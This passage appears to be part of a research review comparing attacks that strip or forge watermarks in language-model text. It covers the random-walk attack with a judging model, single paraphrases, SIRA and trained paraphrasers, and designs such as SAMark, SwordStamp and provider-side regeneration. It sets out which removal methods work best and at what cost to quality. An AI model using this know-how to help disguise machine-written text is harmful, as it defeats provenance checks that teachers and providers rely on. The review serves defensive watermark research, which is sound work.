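| Watermark | Steps allowed | Average detection score before | Average detection score after | GPT-4's average verdict |
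|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 300 | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 300 | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, a value that unmarked text exceeds about 5% of the time. The usual threshold for the green list is 4, and Zhang and colleagues used 6 for Unigram, so the attack lowered the averages more than it needed to.

To check that T5 could not have written the passages itself, Zhang and colleagues had it continue 40 of the articles alone. GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked passage every time. By pairing T5 with a judge, the attack had therefore produced text well beyond T5's own ability. Longer passages gave little protection, because the score of attacked text levelled off with length while the score of unattacked text kept rising.

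The small numbers in the last column are weaker evidence about quality than they appear to be. A passage that GPT-4 rated slightly worse than the original counted as 0, the same as a tie. The average also covers only passages from which the attack removed the watermark, so it does not measure how often the attack succeeds. The software checked each version with the detector and stopped once the score fell below 1.645, which few real attackers could do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without a detector stop only after replacing about 70% of the words in a 500-token text.

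One published example shows how well the attack worked and what GPT-4 overlooked. The marked passage described Hakeem Butler, an American football player, at a scouting event in Indianapolis, and its z-score was 7.34. The score fell to 4.59 after 10 accepted changes, 2.78 after 15 and 1.29 after 25. GPT-4's verdict was 0 at every published stage, up to 50 changes. But by the tenth change, a bus journey from Iowa had become a drive to Indianapolis down Interstate 35, which does not go there. Later changes altered the player's quoted words. A reader who knew the facts would notice these errors, and any editor would notice the repetition in the final version: "Butler, though, is different. He is different."

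### Whether the walk forgets where it started

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the theorem's assumptions separately, on longer texts from a stronger model. Llama-3.1-70B wrote stories, essays and news articles of about 650 words in response to 30 prompts, ranging from "Write a 500-word story" to a paragraph of detailed instructions. It used three watermarks, the green list, SIR and Adaptive. SIR chooses its green tokens by the meaning of the preceding text. Adaptive also uses meaning but marks only the tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain.

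The researchers could not compute the mixing time, so they tested whether a language model could still trace an altered text to its starting point, which would be impossible after mixing. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the attack on one of them, and at intervals asked Llama-3.1-70B which answer the altered text came from. They asked twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and required the right choice both times. Each of the 4,555 tests covered about ten versions from one walk, and the whole test failed if the model failed on any version.

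Llama failed 53 tests. GPT-4o solved 49 of these, and o3-mini-high, a model that reasons before it answers, solved the other four. Harel-Canada and colleagues then made the task harder by allowing 500 sentence rewrites and using only the most detailed prompts, whose answers resemble one another from the start. Llama failed 13 of the 54 harder tests and GPT-4o failed three, but o3-mini-high again solved all that remained. Every text was still traceable to its source, so none of the walks had mixed.

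This is strong evidence that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to walks of a few hundred steps. It is much weaker evidence that watermarks survive such walks, because a text can remain traceable in ways that a detector ignores. One of the hardest cases was an essay on space exploration after 108 sentence rewrites. Almost every sentence had new wording, but the essay still made the same points in the same order and still gave 2024 as the date for NASA's Artemis programme, which only one of the two originals mentioned. A green-list detector counts tokens, most of which had changed, and ignores the order of the points and the date.

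Mixing is therefore enough to remove a watermark but not necessary, because the score only has to fall below the threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, sentence rewriting lowered the average green-list score from 5.32 to 0.52 and removed the watermark from 75% of the texts, although the same kind of walk never hid a text's origin. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether these figures are for the green list or SIR, but scores of this size fit the green list.) Zhang and colleagues' football story also lost its watermark long before it stopped being recognisable.

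The critics' best answer is that the attack is no longer universal without mixing. Its success then depends on the watermark, and an attacker who doesn't know the scheme can't tell how many steps are enough. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured part of the effect of not knowing when to stop. The removal rate was 26% after a fixed number of steps. It would have been 36% if the attacker could have stopped each walk at its lowest detection score, which requires access to the detector. In some texts, then, the score had fallen below the threshold and later risen above it again.

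The Adaptive watermark resisted most of the attacks. Sentence rewriting removed it from only 19% of texts, and replacing single words never removed it. But Adaptive was also by far the strongest mark before the attacks. Its average score was about 15 standard deviations above that of unmarked text, compared with about six for the green list and three for SIR. It also damaged the writing. Texts marked with Adaptive averaged 16 grammatical errors, against fewer than four in unmarked text from the same model. Some of these errors came from the software cutting long texts off mid-sentence, but one text had more than 250 errors, mostly capital letters in the middle of words. Few providers would accept such damage, so Adaptive's resistance is weak evidence of what a usable watermark can achieve.

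### How well models judge quality

The quality oracle is the more serious problem for the attacker. To test possible oracles, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated watermarked answers to 100 varied prompts and altered each up to 20 times. Several of the researchers then compared the versions after the first, tenth and twentieth alterations with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 441 of 795 comparisons, called 341 a tie and preferred the altered text in 13.

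They set aside 239 of these comparisons to test 24 combinations of model and method. The best was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on the other comparisons. Its F1, a score that both wrong approvals and wrong rejections reduce, was 77.4%. When it approved a text, the human readers agreed 74.5% of the time, so about one approval in four was wrong. GPT-4o was too expensive for attacks with many steps, so the main experiments used InternLM, a reward model that can run on an attacker's own hardware. Its F1 was 69.8%, and about one in three of its approvals was wrong.

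F1 treats wrong rejections and wrong approvals as equally bad, but in this attack a wrong rejection only slows the walk, while a wrong approval can do lasting damage to the text. An attacker who cares about quality should therefore prefer a strict judge. Harel-Canada and colleagues found one when they used Llama-3.1-70B without further training and told it which text was an edited version of the other. The human readers agreed with 84.6% of its approvals, a higher share than for any other judge, although its F1 was only 66.9%.

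But a judge that does well on a benchmark may not do as well in a long attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran 150-step attacks with two judges, InternLM and a trained Llama that saw a list of the edits. The trained Llama had the higher F1, at 76.9%, but readers found the quality intact in only 40% of its final texts, compared with 48% for InternLM. The researchers suspect that the list of edits became too long and confusing after 20 steps, the limit they had used in training. They did not include the strict judge in this comparison, so its effect on a full attack remains unknown.

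Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that verification may be harder than generation for language models. They suggest that training on finished writing teaches a model to produce fluent text but rarely shows it how an editor finds fault with a draft. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The human labels are also an imperfect standard. The paper doesn't report how often two readers agreed about the same pair, and people often disagree when one text is only slightly worse than another, so even a perfect judge might score well below 100%.

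Greater general ability did not reliably make a better judge among these models, which date from 2024 or earlier. After training on the human labels, GPT-4o was less than half a percentage point ahead of the much smaller Llama. Two reward models that scored above 94 on a public leaderboard had F1 scores of only 54% and 26% on the edited texts. The far more capable language models released since may therefore not be much better judges. But Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain the attack, and o3-mini-high's performance in their mixing test shows how much such models could detect even then.

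There is little evidence on newer judges. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) had two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, compare original texts with their attacked versions. Neither model consistently preferred an attacked text when the order was reversed, but they differed in how often they preferred the original and how often they called a tie. The paper warns that neither can replace human evaluation. Both are small enough to run locally, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Researchers could test those models directly on the 795 human comparisons.

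### How small judging errors add up

The loop may accept hundreds of changes, so a small risk of damage at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose, for example, that each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of doing lasting damage that the judge misses. The probability that the text is still undamaged after n changes is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 78% after 25 changes, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. If the risk were 0.1% per change, the probability after 300 changes would be 74%.

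The benchmark's error rates do not translate directly into the risk that an accepted change does lasting damage. If one accepted change in four did such damage, independently of the others, only 6% of texts would survive ten changes. But after attacks that rewrote single sentences, readers accepted 28 of the 60 texts they reviewed. Each of those attacks proposed 150 changes and the judge approved about 74% of them, so each text had undergone about 111 changes. Under the same assumption of independence, a survival rate of 28 in 60 implies a risk of about 0.7% per accepted change.

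The two rates differ so much because the benchmark comparisons concern whole texts, including some with many accumulated changes, rather than the harm done by one change. In the attack, the judge also compares every new version with the original, so it can catch damage it missed earlier, and later rewrites may remove that damage. But these repeated checks don't help if the judge overlooks the same kind of fault every time, as happened with the football story.

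By the same calculation, an attacker who wanted 90% of texts to survive 111 changes would need to cut the risk to about 0.1% per change, a sevenfold reduction. The alternative is to make fewer changes, so the attacker needs to know when the watermark is gone, because any change after that only adds risk.

Some of the decline in quality may also have come from the rule for accepting changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a text as acceptable if its InternLM score stayed within 0.46 of the original's. Averaged over all the attacks, the score fell by 0.32, from 0.35 to 0.03. This was within the limit, so a text could have passed even if the judge measured the decline correctly. The limit was generous, given that unmarked texts from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B differed by an average of about 1.6 on the same scale. A tighter limit might have protected quality better, but it would have rejected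 more proposed changes and perhaps left more watermarks in place.

### From single words to whole documents

Zhang and colleagues replaced six words at a time. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared seven perturbation oracles, whose changes ranged from replacing a single word to rewriting the whole text. They allowed 1,000 proposals for the smallest changes and 100 for the largest. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three watermarks. The final column counts only removals where the readers judged the resulting text at least as good as the original.

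| What each proposal rewrites | Words changed per proposal | Proposals the judge approved | Watermark removed | Removed with quality intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 1.8 | 80% | 26% | 2% |
| A word where a model was uncertain | 1.1 | 82% | 9% | 0% |
| A span of six tokens | 8.7 | 67% | 24% | 11% |
| A sentence | 31 | 74% | 50% | 25% |
| A sentence, then the rest to match | 105 | 54% | 21% | 12% |
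| The whole text, by a chat model | 138 | 42% | 8% | 6% |
| The whole text, by a paraphrasing model | 216 | 36% | 45% | 17% |

Single-word changes show most clearly how errors accumulate. The judge approved about four in five of them, but readers accepted only five of the 61 texts whose watermarks these changes had removed. On green-list text, random word replacement more than doubled the number of grammatical errors. Each replacement may have looked harmless, but after hundreds of them the text no longer read naturally. Replacing words where a model was uncertain removed fewer watermarks than random replacement and did no better on quality, even though those positions carry most of the watermark.

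Sentence rewriting did best because it changed many tokens at once while keeping the grammar sound. The average number of grammatical errors in green-list text rose only from 2.86 to 2.93. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced each rewrite in less than a second, so 150 rewrites took about two and a half minutes, plus the time for judging.

Larger rewrites move further through the space of possible texts at each step, but the judge rejects more of them. For about one prompt in eight, the judge rejected every proposal that rewrote the whole text, so the walk never began. The paraphrasing model also took an average of 213 seconds per proposal, or about six hours for 100 proposals. The chat model was faster, but it changed only 138 of about 650 words each time. It seems to have copied much of the text unchanged, which would explain why so many watermarks survived.

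### What the removal rates measure

The headline figures of 26% and 10% are averages over 21 combinations of oracle and watermark, some of which work so poorly that no informed attacker would use them. Sentence rewriting alone removed half of the watermarks, and a quarter with quality intact. It did best against the green list, removing 75% of the watermarks, and about 49% with quality intact. The critics can reply that an attacker doesn't know in advance which method suits an unknown watermark. The paraphrasing model, for example, was more than twice as effective as sentence rewriting against Adaptive. But sentence rewriting had the best overall record, so an attacker who had read the paper would presumably start with it.

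These figures are also uncertain, because readers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. The 49% is based on 13 acceptable texts out of 20. With so small a sample, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, which would put successful removal between roughly 30% and 63%. Most of the ten reviewers had a background in science or engineering, and none had specialist training in language.

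Harel-Canada and colleagues also set a demanding threshold, counting a watermark as removed only if the score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. For the green list this meant a z-score below 1.27, a threshold that would wrongly flag about 2.3% of unmarked texts. A provider who wanted far fewer false accusations might use a threshold of 4. The attack brought the average green-list score below 4 with all seven oracles, including those that rarely got a text below 1.27. It would therefore have evaded such a detector more often, although the texts would have been no better written.

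The standard for quality was equally strict, because an attacked text failed whenever a reader preferred the original. If two texts are equally good and readers call a tie in 20% of comparisons, they will still prefer the original in about 40%. If they never call a tie, they will prefer it in about 50%. Readers preferred the original in 172 of 289 pairs (60%), so the attacks did real damage overall. For sentence rewriting the figure was 32 of 60 (53%), which is closer to what equally good texts would produce, though it still indicates some damage if ties were common. Zhang and colleagues ignored slight preferences, so their measure probably understated the damage. The true loss of quality probably lies between the results of the two measures.

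The texts also differed. Zhang and colleagues attacked short news passages from a weak model, and first discarded highly repetitive watermarked passages. Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked texts several times as long from a much stronger model, and kept the badly distorted ones. Removing a watermark from a longer text takes more changes, and a weak editing model can do more damage to better writing. The 2025 results are therefore the better guide for a student with a full-length essay from a capable model.

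### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have rerun the random walk, mostly to compare other methods with it. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, tested it in a study of three open models with about eight billion parameters each: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. They set each detector to flag 5% of unmarked texts and measured how many marked texts it caught before and after the attack.

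| Watermark | Caught before the walk | Caught after the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| DIPMark | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| ITS-Edit | 83.5% | 53.6% |
| Exp-Edit | 85.9% | 24.0% |
| AAR | 95.9% | 24.2% |

DIPMark reweights the model's token probabilities, while the last three schemes in the table use the key to determine which token the software samples. About two in five of the texts that the detector would have caught escaped under the green-list scheme, and about three in four under AAR, Scott Aaronson's scheme. These results are much better for the attacker than the 26% average of Harel-Canada and colleagues, but no scheme's detection rate fell to the 5% rate for unmarked text. A provider with a stricter threshold would have missed more of the watermarked texts, whether attacked or not.

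Text quality fell at the same time. On a writing benchmark, the average score dropped from 4.10 to 3.61, and the walk raised the total running time to about ten times that of writing the marked text alone. On school-level mathematics problems, the share of correct answers fell from 51.1% to 46.7%. This decline suggests that the judge was unreliable even on worked solutions, which are easier to check than essays, because a reliable judge would have rejected any change that made a correct answer wrong. However, Wu and colleagues were promoting a different attack and had little reason to optimise this one.

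*MarkSec* (2026), which compares several attacks on watermarked text from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, also found that the random walk reduced quality substantially. On text marked with the green list or Unigram, an automatic judge gave the random walk's results average scores between 2.7 and 3.1, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 for a language model's paraphrases of the marked text.

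## Whether faster forms of rewriting succeed where the random walk fails

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested forms of the random walk, which removed only 26% of watermarks, or 10% with quality intact. An attacker could instead have an open-source language model rewrite the whole passage once, which takes seconds, while the walk can take minutes or hours. A single rewrite changes most of the tokens together, so errors can't build up over a long chain of edits. But this method has no quality oracle to reject a bad result.

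Harel-Canada and colleagues had little success with whole-text rewriting by a chat model, but their model left most of each passage unchanged. Tests in which the model reworded more of the passage had very different results.

### How the ranking changes when the text must stay good

*MarkSec* compares five attacks on six watermarks, including the green list, Unigram, SIR and SynthID-Text. The marked text came from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%. It reports two success rates. The raw rate is the share of detected texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. The quality-constrained rate counts a removal only if Prometheus, an open language model trained to grade other models' writing, also gives the new text at least 3 points out of 5.

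The table gives averages over the combinations of watermark and model, for text that continues passages from the web.

| Attack | Watermark removed (share of detected texts) | Removed with adequate quality (share of all texts) |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA, a targeted rewriting attack | 90% | 51% |
| One plain rewrite by a language model | 87% | 69% |
| Token editing guided by the provider's model | 85% | 29% |
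| DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase | 82% | 59% |
| Random walk | 79% | 36% |

SIRA is the best attack when judged only on watermark removal. When the text also has to be good, plain rewriting leads by ten percentage points and SIRA drops to third. Token editing drops to last, even though it assumes access to token probabilities from the provider's model, which most attackers lack.

The quality requirement strongly affected the results for SynthID-Text, the scheme behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. With Llama and Qwen as the marked models, token editing removed the watermark from 186 of 191 detected passages, but only 49 of the new texts reached the quality threshold. Plain rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of those reached the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 4 points, plain rewriting's success rate fell only from 85% to 77%, and its lead over the next best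 attack grew from 17 to 25 percentage points.

The random walk therefore does badly in this comparison, as its critics would expect, but the watermarks also do badly, because an attacker can use a simpler and more successful method instead.

Lost quality explains only part of the gap between the table's two columns, because they have different denominators. A text that the detector missed before the attack cannot count as a quality-constrained success. When the watermarked models answered general instructions instead of continuing web text, the detector caught only 113 of 200 SynthID-Text passages before the attack. Plain rewriting removed the watermark from 112 of them, and 104 of the new texts were good enough. The reported success rate is 52% because it is calculated over all 200 passages, but the rate among the 113 that the detector caught is 92%.

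No human graded these texts. The researchers screened all 26,096 attacked texts with simple rules and inspected 251 suspicious ones with an AI system's help. They found 254 unusable texts in total, too few to change which attack ranked first. Such screening finds empty, repetitive or irrelevant text, but it can easily miss a changed date or an invented quotation. Prometheus may miss such errors too, as GPT-4 did in the football story. The 69% is therefore better evidence of how well the rewrites read than of whether they kept the original facts.

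### Why tests of the same attack disagree

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, built WaterPark, a platform that covers ten watermarks and twelve attacks. For their main results, Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote conclusions to academic papers. The table shows how often the detector caught the marked text at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | No attack | DIPPER, mild | DIPPER, stronger | Translation into French and back |
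|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99% | 67% | 49% | 22% |
| Unigram | 99% | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| Unbiased Watermark | 98% | 51% | 10% | 26% |
| SIR | 98% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

Unigram's single fixed list explains why it survives paraphrase better than the others, which take their lists from the preceding text.

Unlike *MarkSec*, WaterPark measures quality separately from removal. Liang and colleagues automatically scored how closely the attacked text resembled the original and found that most attacks preserved its meaning on average. But readers can't tell from two separate averages how many texts passed both tests. If 60% escaped detection and 60% kept their meaning, the share that did both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

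The two studies also disagree about Unigram. In WaterPark, DIPPER barely weakened it, but in *MarkSec* the same paraphraser removed 60% to 85% of the Unigram watermarks that the detector had caught. *MarkSec* set DIPPER to reword more heavily than WaterPark did. Its watermark was also weaker to begin with, since the detector caught only 72% to 90% of the unattacked texts, and a passage that scores just above the detection threshold takes little rewording to fall below it.

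*Vaporizer* (2026) reports a success rate of only 23% for its best attack on what appears to be the Unigram scheme. Some cruder edits it tested, such as replacing words with synonyms, left the text with roughly nine to eleven times as many grammatical errors as the original. A removal rate therefore applies only to the combination of watermark, marked model and strength of rewording that was tested, even if another test uses an attack with the same name.

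The highest published rates come from attacks designed or trained specifically to evade watermarks. In *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that SIRA removed seven recent watermarks with a success rate of nearly 100%. They require the attacked text to keep a minimum similarity in meaning to the watermarked text. *MarkSec* tested SIRA independently, and the 51% in the table is a more useful estimate of how often SIRA leaves usable text.

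Hwang, Park and Ok (2025), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, report that their attack, BIRA, evaded detection more than 99% of the time. This figure measures only evasion. They also aim to preserve the text's meaning, and they assess its quality separately.

Carmona and colleagues describe two further attacks that train a paraphraser to evade watermarks. RLCracker learns from a few watermarked texts without using the detector. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, who presented the other attack at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained their paraphraser against one watermark and found that it also evaded others.

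Carmona and colleagues tested a version of the second paraphraser, trained to evade Unigram, on other schemes as well. They measured how much of each detector's advantage over guessing remained when telling marked from unmarked text. On text from OPT-1.3B, a green list that depends on four preceding tokens kept 7% of this advantage, SynthID-Text kept 34%, and Unigram, the training target, kept 85%. A detector can keep most of its advantage on this measure and still miss many texts at a strict threshold, so the Unigram result is less reassuring than it seems. Carmona and colleagues did not check the quality of the paraphrased texts.

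### New designs and generic paraphrase

Defenders have responded with watermarks that depend less on exact wording. SemStamp places its watermark in the meaning of whole sentences, but the previous sentence determines which meanings count as valid. If a paraphrase reorders the sentences, the detector checks many of them against the wrong set of valid meanings.

*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence on order. Its key defines two directions in the space of sentence embeddings, each with a positive and a negative side. For every answer, the software picks one side of each direction at random. It then drafts 64 candidates for each sentence and chooses one that lies on the selected sides, preferring candidates well away from the boundary. The detector infers the selected sides from where most of the sentences lie, then scores how strongly the sentences agree. Shuffling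 the sentences doesn't change this score.

Huo and colleagues tested the design by having GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase marked text from two open models. Under the more demanding of two paraphrasing instructions, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector still caught 73% to 90% of the SAMark texts, depending on the model and the type of text. It caught 27% to 46% of the green-list texts and 10% to 25% of the SynthID-Text ones. SAMark needs extra computing time because it generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps.

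These results support the idea that a watermark in meaning can survive rewriting that destroys one in tokens. But none of the attacks, which also included translation and word replacement, used knowledge of how SAMark works. Huo and colleagues judged the quality of the marked text before the attack, but not whether the paraphrases stayed faithful to it.

A watermark for identifying stolen models did less well against generic paraphrase. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek designed it for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. They train three secretly chosen experts to favour the tokens on a green list. A thief who copies the model also copies the watermark, and cannot switch it off by changing the sampling software. To check a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model to find where the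 three experts are active, then counts the green tokens at those points.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of unaltered texts from the model OLMoE and 91.6% of those from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. After another model paraphrased the texts, the detection rates fell to 34.9% and 57.0%. Te Lintelo and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity that is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The paraphrases averaged 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt, so they stayed fairly close to the originals.

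The researchers tested attackers who knew the algorithm and altered the stolen model, but the paraphraser knew nothing about the watermark. Even so, it weakened the watermark more than 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary text, after which the detector still caught 60% to 66% of the model's texts. If the only goal is to hide where a text came from, rewriting the text works better than retraining the model and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

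### Attackers who know the design

Providers have published much of how their watermarks work, so a test against an attacker who ignores this information can make a watermark look safer than it is. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* adapts its attack to each design. The attacker has the marked text and a description of the scheme, but not the key, the detector or the provider's encoder. The attack rewords the text and changes the order and boundaries of its sentences.

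A removal counts as successful only if the new text preserves at least 90% of the original content. An open language model, Qwen3-32B, scores this on whether the rewrite keeps the original's points and details, adds new claims or contradicts the original. The table shows results for news text at a false positive rate of 5%. PMark is an earlier sentence-level scheme by some of SAMark's designers, and k-SemStamp is a variant of SemStamp. SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp are the paper's own designs.

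| Watermark | Unattacked texts caught | Success of DIPPER | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 93.1% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| PMark | 97.2% | 26.9% | 46.1% |
| k-SemStamp | 97.1% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 18.7% | 32.6% |
| SwordStamp | 94.9% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
| k-SwordStamp | 97.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

SAMark resisted DIPPER better than the three older schemes, which agrees with the findings of Huo and colleagues. The adapted attack still succeeded on about a third of SAMark's texts. These successes include some texts that the detector had missed even before the attack, because the study does not exclude them. SAMark's detector missed 13.8% of unattacked texts.

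At a false positive rate of 1%, that detector caught only 45.7% of unattacked texts, far below the 94% to 99% that Huo and colleagues reported. One explanation is that the detector infers the chosen sides from the text it is testing, so an ordinary article that keeps to one subject can also score highly because its sentences lie close together. The provider then has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging such articles, and so misses many marked texts.

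SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp use the same valid regions of meaning throughout a text, so reordering the text does not affect the watermark. They choose the candidate that lies deepest inside a valid region, and they mark fragments of at most 15 words instead of whole sentences, so splitting or merging sentences does less damage. These changes require more computing time and reduce quality somewhat. k-SwordStamp generates an average of 107 candidates per sentence, compared with about five for k-SemStamp, and the judge's rating of the marked text falls from 80.6% to 76.2%.

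The 10.8% for k-SwordStamp is the best result for a defender in any of these tests that require the content to survive. A stronger attack might succeed more often, because this one used a single small paraphraser, with three billion parameters, and no quality oracle to discard bad rewrites. In a separate test, an attacker who had the key and the detector succeeded on up to 39.7% of k-SwordStamp texts, compared with 65.5% for k-SemStamp. Few real attackers would have that much access. All the texts were English news passages of at most about 256 tokens, and nobody has shown that the result holds for essays.

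Learning about a particular key doesn't always help much. *MarkSec* tested five attacks that collect information about which tokens a green-list watermark favours, then use it to remove the mark. The best one beat the best generic attack by 13 percentage points in one setting and by 3 in another, and did slightly worse in the remaining two. If a paraphrase that takes little effort already removes most watermarks, there is little left to gain from studying the key.

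### Removal and forgery pull in opposite directions

Knowledge of the favoured tokens matters most for forgery, because a forger has to reproduce the pattern, not just disturb it. Carmona and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the design will choose whichever attack the design resists less. An attacker can count words in marked text to learn a green list that recurs often, whereas a list that depends on several preceding tokens is hard to learn but easy to disrupt by paraphrase.

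Their measurements fit this account. The table's forgery columns give the share of the best forger's texts that the detector accepted at a 5% false positive rate, so a value near 5% means the forger learned almost nothing. The removal columns give the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit destroyed.

| Watermark | Forged, OPT-1.3B | Signal removed, OPT-1.3B | Forged, Mistral-7B | Signal removed, Mistral-7B |
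|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, four preceding tokens | 5% | 93% | 7% | 80% |
| SynthID-Text | 6% | 66% | 9% | 68% |
| KeyedLex | 33% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| SIR | 87% | 25% | 94% | 22% |
| Green list, one preceding token | 94% | 37% | 90% | 41% |
| Unigram | 100% | 15% | 100% | 18% |

KeyedLex, their own design, is meant as a compromise. It sorts sentences into four groups by their mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, and gives each group a secret green list. Each sentence's group determines which list is used for the next sentence. Replacing each word with another of the same class leaves the mix unchanged, so the reworded sentence would still select the same list. The detector tries all four lists on every sentence, so it can still find the watermark after a paraphrase has changed the previous sentence's grammar.

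KeyedLex does modestly better than SynthID-Text when each is judged by the worse of its two results, at 53% and 60% against 66% and 68%. But this comparison counts an accepted forgery as equal to a lost share of detection, although they are different kinds of harm. On Mistral-7B, the detector accepted 56% of forged KeyedLex texts and only 9% of forged SynthID-Text ones, so a provider who worries most about false accusations would have good reason to stay with SynthID-Text. KeyedLex is also harder to detect before any attack. On OPT-1.3B, its detector caught 87.5% of unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while SynthID-Text's detector caught them all.

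Carmona and colleagues tested KeyedLex against edits that exploit its design. Removing all punctuation, which hides where sentences begin and end, destroyed about half of its signal and all of SemStamp's. Few people would hand in an essay without punctuation, so a test that required good text would probably have rejected this attack. When the detector read blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences, it kept 96% of its signal without punctuation, but the share of forgeries it accepted rose from 30% to 54%. No paraphraser in these tests had trained against KeyedLex, so its resistance to the strongest kind of removal attack remains unknown.

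The forgery results also depend on the forger's access. The forgers in the table learn only from collected text. In *MarkSec*, an attacker who could also query the marked model and see its token probabilities produced green-list forgeries. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of them, and 47% to 64% were also of adequate quality. This held even when the list depended on three preceding tokens, which should make it hard to learn. But the watermark-removal version of the attack failed completely on that design, so the result needs confirmation. On a one-token green list, another published forger fooled the detector in at least 90% of attempts in tests by Carmona and colleagues, but in no more than 1% in *MarkSec*. Until researchers explain this difference, no single test can establish that a watermark is safe from forgery.

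### A test that could settle the matter

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by running every attack on the same marked texts with the same detector settings. They would need to report separately how many texts the detector missed before the attack, because *MarkSec* does not count these as successful attacks, while the study of k-SwordStamp does. The texts should include full-length essays as well as short news passages.

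Human readers would have to judge the results. Without knowing which attack had produced each text, they could assess whether it is still a good answer to the prompt and whether it preserves the claims and details of the original. With about 500 texts per combination of watermark and attack, researchers could measure a success rate near 30% to within 4 percentage points either way. In the 2025 study of the random walk, readers reviewed 20 texts per combination, which gives a margin of about 20 points.

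The marked text should come from current models and preferably carry watermarks that people encounter in practice. Carmona and colleagues note that they could test only the published version of SynthID-Text, because the versions Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. The companies could run their detectors for outside researchers without revealing the keys.

Finally, the attackers should know each design and be able to train a paraphraser against it, within a fixed computing budget. The same test should include attempts at forgery, so that a design can't gain resistance to paraphrase by becoming easy to imitate. If k-SwordStamp or a similar design kept successful removal near 10% under these conditions, the case for robust watermarks would be much stronger. If one plain rewrite still removed most watermarks and human readers accepted the results, the slowness of the random walk would offer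 little protection.

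## The case for regenerating the watermark before checking

After an attacker rewrites a text to remove its watermark, the provider can add a new one by rewriting the text again. A teacher would send a suspect essay to the provider, whose watermarking model would rewrite it, and the detector would score the new version instead of the submitted one. The method of removal would not matter, because the new watermark does not depend on anything left of the first.

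The provider also has the easier job. The attacker needs a text that somebody will want to read, and checking every change for quality makes the attack slow. Nobody has to read the regenerated text, so the provider can accept clumsier wording in return for a stronger watermark. The provider has the key and usually a better model, and needs one rewrite instead of hundreds of small steps. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the attacker makes the last change before detection, but with regeneration the provider does.

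There appears to be no published test of this idea against the oracle attack on text, although a thesis or project report may contain one. Such a test would strip marked texts, regenerate them and run the detector, then put human writing through the same steps to count false positives. The available evidence is indirect, and it concerns four different procedures:

1. The provider's model rewrites the suspect text, and the detector looks for a watermark in the new version.
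2. The model rewrites the suspect text, and the verifier measures how much it changed, on the theory that a model alters its own text less.
3. Software tries to restore the text's original sentence structure, and the detector looks for what remains of the original watermark.
4. The provider adds a fresh watermark while it still knows that a model wrote the text.

### Rewriting the text and running the detector

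Adding a watermark to existing text is called post-hoc watermarking. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) studied it mainly as a way to protect copyrighted documents. Their software splits a document into chunks and has a language model paraphrase each one, with the preceding rewritten text as context. The software adds the watermark as the model samples the words of the paraphrase, just as it would for new text. The detector combines the evidence from all the chunks.

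One example is the scene in *A Christmas Carol* where Scrooge tells a ghost that it may be the product of indigestion. After a small Llama model rewrote the passage, its detection score was one that unmarked text would reach about 1.7 times in 100,000 (a z-score of about 4.1). Its similarity in meaning to the original, measured automatically, was 0.904, where 1 means identical. But the rewrite dropped Scrooge's crumb of cheese and changed his pun "There's more of gravy than of grave about you" to "There's more of gristle than of flesh about you". These changes would matter to a publisher who wanted to print the new version, but not to a provider who only wanted to run a detector on it.

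In a larger test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote Wikipedia passages while applying Scott Aaronson's watermark. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The table shows how rarely unmarked text would score as high as the median rewritten passage of 400 to 600 tokens. The figures in brackets give the similarity to the original.

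| Temperature | English | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 68 (0.960) | 1 in 6 (0.946) | 1 in 23 (0.908) |
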